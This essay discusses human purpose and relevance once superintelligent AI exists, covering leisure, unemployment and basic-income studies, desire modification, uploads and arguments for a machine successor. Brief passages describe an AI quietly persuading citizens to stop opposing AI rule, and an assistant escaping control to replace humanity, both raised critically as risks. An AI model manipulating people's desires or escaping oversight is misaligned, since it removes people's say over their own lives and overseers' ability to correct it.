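In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher describes two ways people can respond when machines outperform them. They can merge with machines to stay competitive, or retreat into games and other activities where little is at stake. He prefers games, partly because merging would prolong the competition for work. He argues players can still develop skills, virtues and friendships, even if nothing outside the game depends on who wins.

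Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case. According to Hammerton's review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", when machines do all the jobs, from "deep redundancy", when people have no practical reason to make an effort even for their own benefit. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could cope with the loss of jobs. But under deep redundancy, someone who runs to stay healthy would no longer need to, because tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and a student of Italian could have an AI edit the language into his brain.

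Some purposes might survive even then. An AI could design challenges that fully engage people's abilities, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions another of his suggestions, the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs a particular person to do something. If a friend wants you to speak at her wedding, a machine can't do it for you. Her wish gives you a reason that, unlike a golfer's, you did not invent for yourself. The reason would be weaker if you learned that she asked only to keep you busy.

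Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. If human effort were entirely redundant, nobody could meet that condition. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough, which people could do better in utopia than now. He also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton replies that this requires an account of how much pleasure outweighs how much meaning, and that the book does not provide one.

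### Contact with reality

Someone might be perfectly content and still be missing something. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could make a person floating in a tank feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

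Part of that refusal may come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, then asked whether they would stay in it or return to reality. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% said they would stay. Of those told they were really prisoners, 87% would stay, and even of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco, half would. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly all of them would have chosen to leave. The answers suggest that many people care about reality but will give it up to keep a life they know or to avoid a much worse one.

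Games pass Nozick's test, which is whether people actually do something rather than only experience doing it, fairly well. A climber who turns down a lift to the summit really climbs the mountain, and her partner really holds the rope. She would lose that real achievement if an AI secretly adjusted the rock so that she always succeeded. Artificial purpose therefore meets the test best when people can fail, which means that some will be disappointed.

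### Unemployment and retirement

The best-known study of life without work took place in Marienthal, a factory village near Vienna that lost its only large employer in the Depression. In the winter of 1931–32, researchers collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that long unemployment made people so apathetic that they stopped using even the opportunities they still had. Loans from the village library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free and people had far more time to read.

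This seems to confirm Keynes's fear, but the villagers were also very poor. The families the researchers called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the most apathetic had 19. Because the villagers were living on tiny unemployment benefits, their experience is poor evidence of how people would handle leisure in an extremely rich economy.

Researchers can adjust for income in panel studies, which interview the same people year after year. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years and found that life satisfaction fell when people lost their jobs and, on average, did not fully recover after they found new ones. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt less when a person's partner was also out of work or when regional unemployment was high, and that this pattern was much stronger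 for men. His findings suggest that part of the pain comes from failing to do what everyone else does.

When a long-term unemployed man reaches pension age, his days stay much the same and he is no more useful to anyone, but people now call him a pensioner. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job showed little change on average. So joblessness might make people much less unhappy if nobody were expected to work. People in Marienthal became apathetic even though most households there were out of work, but they had grown up expecting to work and the rest of Austria still did.

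Retirement's effect on well-being is hard to measure because illness makes some people retire and also makes them unhappy. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov (2018) therefore used American pension rules. Many people retire as soon as they can claim a pension, whatever their health, so a change in well-being at that age probably comes from retiring. They found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction. But Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) compared the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and concluded that early retirement had worsened the memory of people in their early sixties.

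Retirees show that people can enjoy years in which no employer needs them. But a retired bus driver has 40 years of work to look back on, and other people think she has earned her rest. A twenty-year-old who will never have a career would have neither advantage. Researchers cannot yet follow a whole generation of people like that.

### Lottery winners and basic income

Lotteries give people money at random without taking away their jobs or standing. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller and could have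 been zero.

Large windfalls therefore don't seem to ruin people the way popular stories about lottery winners suggest. But the winners were free to keep working, and most did. In a related study, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize.

The largest American trial of a basic income, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The participants were between 21 and 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. According to the January 2026 revision, the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and reduced working time by one to two hours a week. People spent the extra time mostly on leisure, and the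 researchers could rule out even small increases in the time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Those who received $1,000 were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference was no longer clear by the second year and had disappeared by the end.

A German trial had a very different result. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. All lived alone when the trial began. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.426 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.250. An update in March 2026 reports that 91% of the overall improvement in well-being remained, on average, in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped. Recipients slept more, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and felt more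 in control of their lives.

The German payments totaled €43,200 per person, yet they raised life satisfaction more than eleven times as much as the Swedish estimate for a $100,000 prize. Bohmann and colleagues think that regular payments are easier to plan a life around than a lump sum. They also point out that each German recipient controlled all the money, whereas the average American household had three members, and that Germany has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but there were few recipients, and they knew that the people paying them hoped the payments would help.

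Bohmann and colleagues add that recipients did not leave the labour force, which probably protected their well-being. The difference in work probably explains little of the contrast with the American trial, because the Americans cut back their work so little. Most recipients in both countries still had jobs and working friends. They also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep up their careers. Neither trial can show how people would live if the payments lasted for life and no employer wanted to hire them.

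### What a job provides besides money

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) argues that a basic income gives people autonomy and safety but does not by itself provide meaning, status, company or daily structure. The German recipients did gain a sense of purpose from cash, but most of them were also working.

The most direct way to separate the effects of work from the effects of pay is to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally work and had little to do. One group walked around their part of the camp recording what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. A second group received the same pay for answering a weekly survey, and a third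 received only a small survey fee.

After two months, the job had raised an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units, while the cash alone had raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.06. Workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than people in the third group. About two thirds were willing to work another week without pay.

The researchers found little evidence that the job helped because of the company of others or the benefit to the community, and it hardly changed how people spent the rest of the day. But workers felt more valuable to their families. The families of the cash group received as much money, so earning it seems to have mattered. This is encouraging in one way, because the job helped even though the counting was simple enough for a camera to do. It would be less encouraging if the job helped only because the workers and their families believed that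 someone needed a person to do it. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to very different places.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service began guaranteeing a job to everyone in Marienthal, and in the rest of its municipality, who had been out of work for about nine months or more. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) reports that no one who was offered a job turned it down. The 62 people in the initial group were matched in pairs, and one person from each pair, chosen at random, started four months before the other. Those who had started reported more structure in their day, more activity, more social contact, a stronger sense of collective purpose and more recognition than those still waiting. The gains largely persisted in later years. Participants' incomes also rose, so the experiment separates the effects of the job from those of the money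 less clearly than the one in Bangladesh.

These findings help show which losses people could make up for without jobs. Income is the easiest to replace, if somebody keeps paying it. The stigma of unemployment would probably fade if nobody worked, as the evidence on German pensioners suggests, though people would need something else to be respected for.

People can have daily structure and company even if the economy doesn't need workers. Schools, monasteries and sports teams provide both. They work because other people notice when someone doesn't turn up, so a timetable sent by an AI to someone's phone would be a poor substitute. Many more such institutions would be needed, and the people who find it hardest to join a club often get most of their company at work. The job guarantee reached such people because it offered them work directly.

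The sense of being needed is the hardest to replace. Teslo writes that she has found almost no satisfying answers to how people might remain useful to one another. Friends can ask for things that only a particular person can give, but that only helps people who already have friends. A government could also invent jobs, as long as workers didn't mind knowing that machines could do them better. Volunteers who restore steam engines don't mind this, but they chose the work and can quit. People assigned to an invented job, such as counting their neighbours, might feel that the state is humouring them.

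### Comparing oneself with others

Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, such as hunger, from the need to feel superior to others. Abundance can satisfy hunger, but it cannot put everyone above average.

How much this matters depends on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose, as an illustration, that a woman's satisfaction is

s = ln y − a·ln r

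where y is her income, r is the average income of the people she compares herself with, and a is how much the comparison matters to her, from 0 to 1. Let a be 0.6. If her income and her neighbours' incomes all grow tenfold, s rises by 0.92. But if she compares herself with the owners of the machines, and their incomes grow a hundredfold while hers grows tenfold, s falls by 0.46. She is ten times richer and less satisfied than before.

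People seem to mind income gaps more when they can see them. Norway's tax records have long been public, but in 2001 it became easy to look up a neighbour's income online. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%. Rich owners who lived out of sight might cause less envy, but it would also be harder to notice if they were using their money to gain political power.

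People may resent the machines less than they resent the machines' owners. Weightlifters don't envy forklifts, and most chess players don't mind that a phone can beat them. The comparison is more likely to hurt people who, like the Go champion Lee Sedol, had hoped to be the best in the world at something, not just the best human. Children who grow up with superintelligence might never form that hope.

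If people compared themselves only with one another, they could also have many rankings instead of one. A town with 200 clubs could have 200 champions, and someone who is bad at chess might be the best baker. This works only while people care more about their own club than about a general measure of success, such as wealth. It also would not satisfy people who think the distribution of wealth is unjust, for example because they believe a few families had no right to take most of the Solar System.

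### Changing what people want

If people were still unhappy, a superintelligence might be able to change their desires through drugs, brain editing or very skilful persuasion. If a former nurse were miserable because nobody needed her, an AI could look for someone who did, or it could remove her wish to be needed. Both might raise her score on a life satisfaction survey by the same amount.

There is a good case for letting people change some of their desires. Smokers already take drugs to reduce their cravings, and Stoics and Buddhists have taught for over two thousand years that it is wise to give up desires one cannot fulfil. If no human can ever again be the best mathematician in the world, someone tormented by that ambition might reasonably ask for help in letting it go, and refusing would leave them to suffer for a principle they may not share.

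It is hard to tell whether the change was good for someone. Economists usually judge people's welfare by whether they get what they prefer. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that this standard fails when an AI can satisfy wants that it helped to create. Asking the nurse afterwards would not settle the question, because an AI that could remove her wish to be needed could also make her glad that it had done so. It could make her equally glad of any other change, so her approval is not evidence that this one was good for her.

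The philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that someone who has been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so her contentment does not show that she has been treated well. Sen concluded that we should also ask what people are able to do and be. By that standard, the AI has given the nurse nothing, because she is as unneeded as before and has only stopped minding. A drug that made a mother stop loving her missing son would likewise end her distress without finding him.

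Dissatisfaction is also politically useful, because people who resent having no say may protest, vote for a change or refuse to cooperate. Suppose most citizens oppose permanent rule by AI, as the American polls suggest, and the AI in charge gently persuades them to stop caring. A later referendum would show overwhelming support, but the AI would have manufactured it. Its owners, if it had any, would have the same incentive to do this. Even an AI that sincerely aimed to make people happy might find it easier to stop them feeling aggrieved than to address the cause.

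This objection is strongest when an AI or a government decides to change a whole population's desires, or makes the change the default. It is much weaker when one adult asks to lose one painful craving. Before deciding, she should at least get advice from someone who gains nothing from her choice, and be able to try the change for a while and then have her old desires restored. If she wants to keep the change both while she has the new desires and after the old ones return, it is hard to say that the AI has simply overruled her. If she wants it in only one of those states, it isn't obvious which preference is really hers, and a cautious rule would leave her with her old desires.

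Slow persuasion may be harder to guard against than brain surgery, because people don't give formal consent before a conversation. In the British trial described earlier, a month of short chats left some people wanting an AI more while liking it less. A superintelligence that talked with someone every day for years could change that person's desires far more, and it might be impossible for either of them to tell which desires were originally the person's own.

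## Changing the human species or being succeeded

Technology might change what people can do instead of what they want. If machines outperform biological humans, people could try to keep up by becoming something other than biological humans. Or they could accept that machines will replace them and count that as a success.

### Selecting embryos

Fertility clinics can already test the genes of several embryos and let the parents choose one. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much this could raise a child's IQ. The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos instead of a random one is

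gain = s × E(n)

where s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs and E(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. Shulman and Bostrom took s to be 7.5 points. E(10) is about 1.54, so choosing the best of 10 embryos adds about 11.5 points. The best of two adds about 4, the best of 100 about 19 and the best of 1,000 about 24.

These figures assume that geneticists can predict IQ from genes much better than they could in 2014. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with the predictors available in 2019, selecting among 10 embryos would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points. Even a gain of 24 points would move an average child only into roughly the top 5% of today's population, and a superintelligence would far outperform the best person alive.

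Shulman and Bostrom also considered turning an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, so that a laboratory could breed several generations without waiting for anyone to grow up. Choosing the best of 10 embryos in each of ten rounds might raise IQ by up to 130 points, beyond the range where IQ scores mean much. But the resulting child would still need about 20 years to become an adult. By comparison, the best AI score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The gifted adult would also be one worker competing with AI systems that a company can run in thousands of copies.

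### Linking a brain to a machine

Adults can't choose new genes, but they might connect their brains to computers. *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, describes Musk's founding of the implant company Neuralink in 2016 as a step towards merging people with AI. In January 2026, Neuralink reported that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. In a separate trial, which Justin Jude and colleagues published in 2026, two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The faster typist reached 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words.

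A speed of 110 characters a minute is a great help to someone who cannot move, but a good typist is several times faster. English carries about one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess most letters from context, so this speed is about two bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people manage only about 10 bits a second even at fast tasks such as expert typing. They think the limit lies in the brain, not the fingers. If so, even a perfect implant would give a healthy person little advantage over a keyboard and screen.

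A person linked to a superintelligence might therefore contribute very little to what the pair decides. Suppose the two of them have to predict how high a river will rise. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combined estimate gives the person's guess a weight of

w = m² / (h² + m²)

where h is the typical size of the person's error and m is the machine's. If the person is typically wrong by 30 centimetres and the machine by 3, the person's guess gets a weight of about 1%. If the machine improves to 3 millimetres, the weight falls to 0.01%. It falls to zero if the machine already knows everything the person knows. Waiting for the person's answer also takes time, during which the river keeps rising.

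The person could still choose the pair's goals, such as whether to save the village or the farmland. But anyone with a loyal AI can do that by talking to it, so an implant would make this more convenient without giving the person more authority. It might reduce the person's control, because a device that can write to the brain could change the person's goals as well as carry them out.

### Uploads and *The Age of Em*

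Uploading would remove the slow brain altogether. Technicians would preserve a brain, scan it in enough detail to record every connection, and simulate it on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, including how each connection changes as the brain learns.

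A successful upload would have most of the advantages that machine minds have over people. It could run faster on a faster computer, travel as data and leave a backup behind. Davis notes that a digital mind can also test changes on copies of itself and keep only the successful ones, whereas a person who has experimental brain surgery risks their only brain. An upload could do the same, but each failed copy it discarded might be a person. Elections would also need new rules, because an uploaded candidate could make a million copies of herself the day before the vote and have them vote for her.

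In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls ems. Employers copy a few hundred of the most productive people again and again, until competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a biological human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans can't compete for work, so they retire and live on their investments.

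At that rate, $10,000 that grew in line with the economy would become about $170 billion in two years, but Hanson warns that people without investments, insurance or charity could starve. To keep this wealth, investors would need the ems to respect their property for those two years, which would feel like 2,000 years to the ems. Hanson thinks the ems probably would, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own property from one another.

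Hanson assumes that uploads arrive before any other kind of AI can do most human work. As of 2026, the reverse looks likely. Uploads would then have to compete with AI systems designed for the job, and simulating a whole brain probably uses more computation than a task like drafting a legal contract needs. Uploads might be no more needed than the biological humans they came from, though they could live much longer and settle other stars with fewer resources.

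### Is an upload the same person?

Suppose a scan leaves a woman unharmed, and an upload with all her memories wakes up in a computer. Each believes she is the woman who was scanned, but they are now two people and could disagree about whether to sell the house. It seems odd to think that the upload would have been the original woman if the scan had killed her.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care whether someone continues their memories and character, even if that someone is not strictly the same person. Others think a mind could survive if surgeons replaced the brain a little at a time. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a robot surgeon doing this by simulating one layer of the brain after another while the patient stayed awake. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 54% favoured the view that replacing a brain with a digital copy is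 death, and 28% favoured the view that the person survives.

An upload's friends and employers might never notice a difference. But if the doubters are right that an upload is only a very good copy of a person, uploading everyone would mean that everyone had died.

### The case for a successor

Moravec thought people could regard machines as their descendants even if the machines did not closely resemble them. In his view, machines could inherit human culture without human genes, and a world they ran would continue the human project, much as today's scientists continue Newton's work.

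Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, wants people to build a "worthy successor" with greater capability and moral value than all of humanity. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. The best argument for this view is that if love, understanding and joy make human lives valuable, then beings capable of much more of all three could have better lives than people do. Preferring humans anyway might then be favouritism, like preferring one's own race. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, who would leave space exploration to robots, accepts the view on the condition that the successors are conscious. Faggella's *Martin Rees* interview is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

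In Arena Magazine, Davis argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life, because biological minds had to come before digital ones. Digital minds have great advantages, she says, but natural selection could never have arranged the billions of tiny switches a computer needs. Carbon compounds could form by chance in early oceans and eventually evolve into creatures able to build computers. Building superintelligence would matter on a cosmic scale, and it would be personal, because AI systems learn from nearly everything people have written. It would also have to be good, which she considers the least certain part.

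She compares this to a finch's beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts although nobody designed it. But finches have such beaks because earlier finches with similar beaks ate better and had more young. No earlier humans survived because they built a superintelligence, so building one would not explain why humans exist.

Davis admits that the machines might turn out badly, and calls building them a bet. She argues that if some things really are better than others, a silicon mind should be able to discover which, and if nothing matters, replacing people loses nothing. This overlooks the possibility that things matter because living creatures care about them. A child's life matters to her parents whether or not a machine could discover that value. A machine might also know what is good and not be motivated to do it. Davis recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar bet at 17, when he called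 building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life". He changed his mind around 2005 and became the best-known critic of building it.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Davis borrowed her central image, the bootloader, from Musk. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and then has nothing more to do. In 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared they were.

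On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it finally revealed Musk's endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk meant that people are building a successor species, and connected this with Musk's recent comments on the moral standing of AI. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) reports that, days after the bootloader post, Musk had written that cruelty to something that believes it is in pain is "not ok".

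IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, treating the remark as a new version of Musk's old warning and noting that he still worries about AI safety. Zhou understood Musk to mean that being a bootloader would be a good fate for humanity, which leaves open whether any humans would survive.

Musk's other statements suggest that he expects people to survive. In a podcast interview broadcast on 20 October, which Huxiu published in Chinese, he compared people under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, with the machines watching from a distance. He said AI still threatened human survival, and that training it to be curious and truthful was the best protection. Gizmodo reports that he earlier predicted AI would care about raising the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars. So the post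 probably doesn't show that he wants people to die out, but it does suggest that he could count the future as a success even if people had little say in it.

### Experience, claims and consent

A successor that felt nothing would be a poor replacement for humans, however much it built. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely connected to brain waves and that current AI has nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since brain waves might be a feature of brains and not of consciousness in general. He would more readily accept successors that were clearly separate individuals than one enormous hive mind. He also doubts that they would have everything people value in a culture, since any ambitious machine will study physics because it is useful but may have no reason to make music.

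A company that wants an obedient assistant does not need to give it joy or friendship. If that assistant escaped control and replaced humanity, the successor would be a runaway tool, which is probably not what Faggella has in mind. His argument therefore supports taking much more care over what people build, rather than accepting whatever wins the current AI race.

Even if the machines were conscious, wise and happier than any human, they would not be entitled to people's homes or lives. A surgeon may not take a dull patient's kidney to save a genius, and few people think that clever people should have more votes. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, examines whether greater capacities would give a being greater moral weight. Machines might take priority over people if moral weight depends on how much pleasure a life contains or how well a being reasons. But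 basic rights might belong equally to every being above some threshold, as they do among humans, in which case a superintelligence would have the same basic rights as any human.

People can also want their own kind to continue without believing that humans are the best thing in the universe. Similarly, a father would not swap his daughter for a more talented child. Most versions of the successionist argument do not require replacing humans anyway, since machines could fill other galaxies while people kept Earth.

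Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a machine successor only as a last resort. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should protect it from extinction. If a virus or climate change were about to end the species anyway, a machine that preserved what people valued might be better than nothing, and it would take nothing from anyone.

Consent is a separate problem. A person may decide to have no children, or to upload herself and leave her body behind, but she can't make that choice for her neighbours. Torres writes that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital beings to take over. The Blue Rose poll suggests that this is an exaggeration, but Torres's claim is much closer to the truth than the idea that people have agreed to a takeover.

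In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people think humans should get out of the way, but that those who do hold very influential positions. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly told guests at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Not all successionists avoid their critics. At a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

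Shapiro, who once believed in replacement, thinks self-interest will prevent it because nobody would invest in a replacement for humanity. But investors could bring it about gradually by funding machines that replace workers, and then soldiers and officials. Shapiro considers this possible but isn't convinced it will happen, partly because people might use superintelligence to perfect the human body instead of abandoning it.

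### Do uploaders want to replace humanity too?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people want the species replaced. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley oppose being succeeded by AI only because they want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Sam Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. Dario Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they carry risks.

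Torres accepts that someone could want uploads and biological humans to live side by side, but considers this "coexistence view" implausible. Torres argues that once posthumans ran everything, they would have no use for biological humans, who would use up resources that posthumans could spend on themselves.

This is a fair warning about the outcome but weaker evidence about anyone's intentions. People can want to upload themselves without wanting everyone else gone, and Torres concedes that Amodei has never publicly called for the species to die out. Uploads would also have parents, children and friends who had stayed biological, which gives them a reason to protect people that an unrelated AI might lack. That reason could fade, because an upload running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience a thousand years for every year its biological sister lived, and might have little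 in common with her after just one of her years.

### What each response would preserve

Embryo selection and implants would leave people recognisably human and could make them healthier and more capable, but they would not make people needed, because machines could improve and multiply much faster than people could.

Uploading might let some people keep their power, if the upload is really the same person and can compete with purpose-built AI. It would not help people who stayed biological. They would depend on their investments and the uploads' goodwill, as they would with any other superintelligence, and they would have lost some of their most capable potential allies to uploading.

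Successionists give up the aim of keeping people relevant. At best, their view explains how human history could have been worthwhile even if machines inherited everything. That may comfort someone who helped build the machines, but it offers much less to people born afterwards, who would still want friends who needed them and some say in how they lived.
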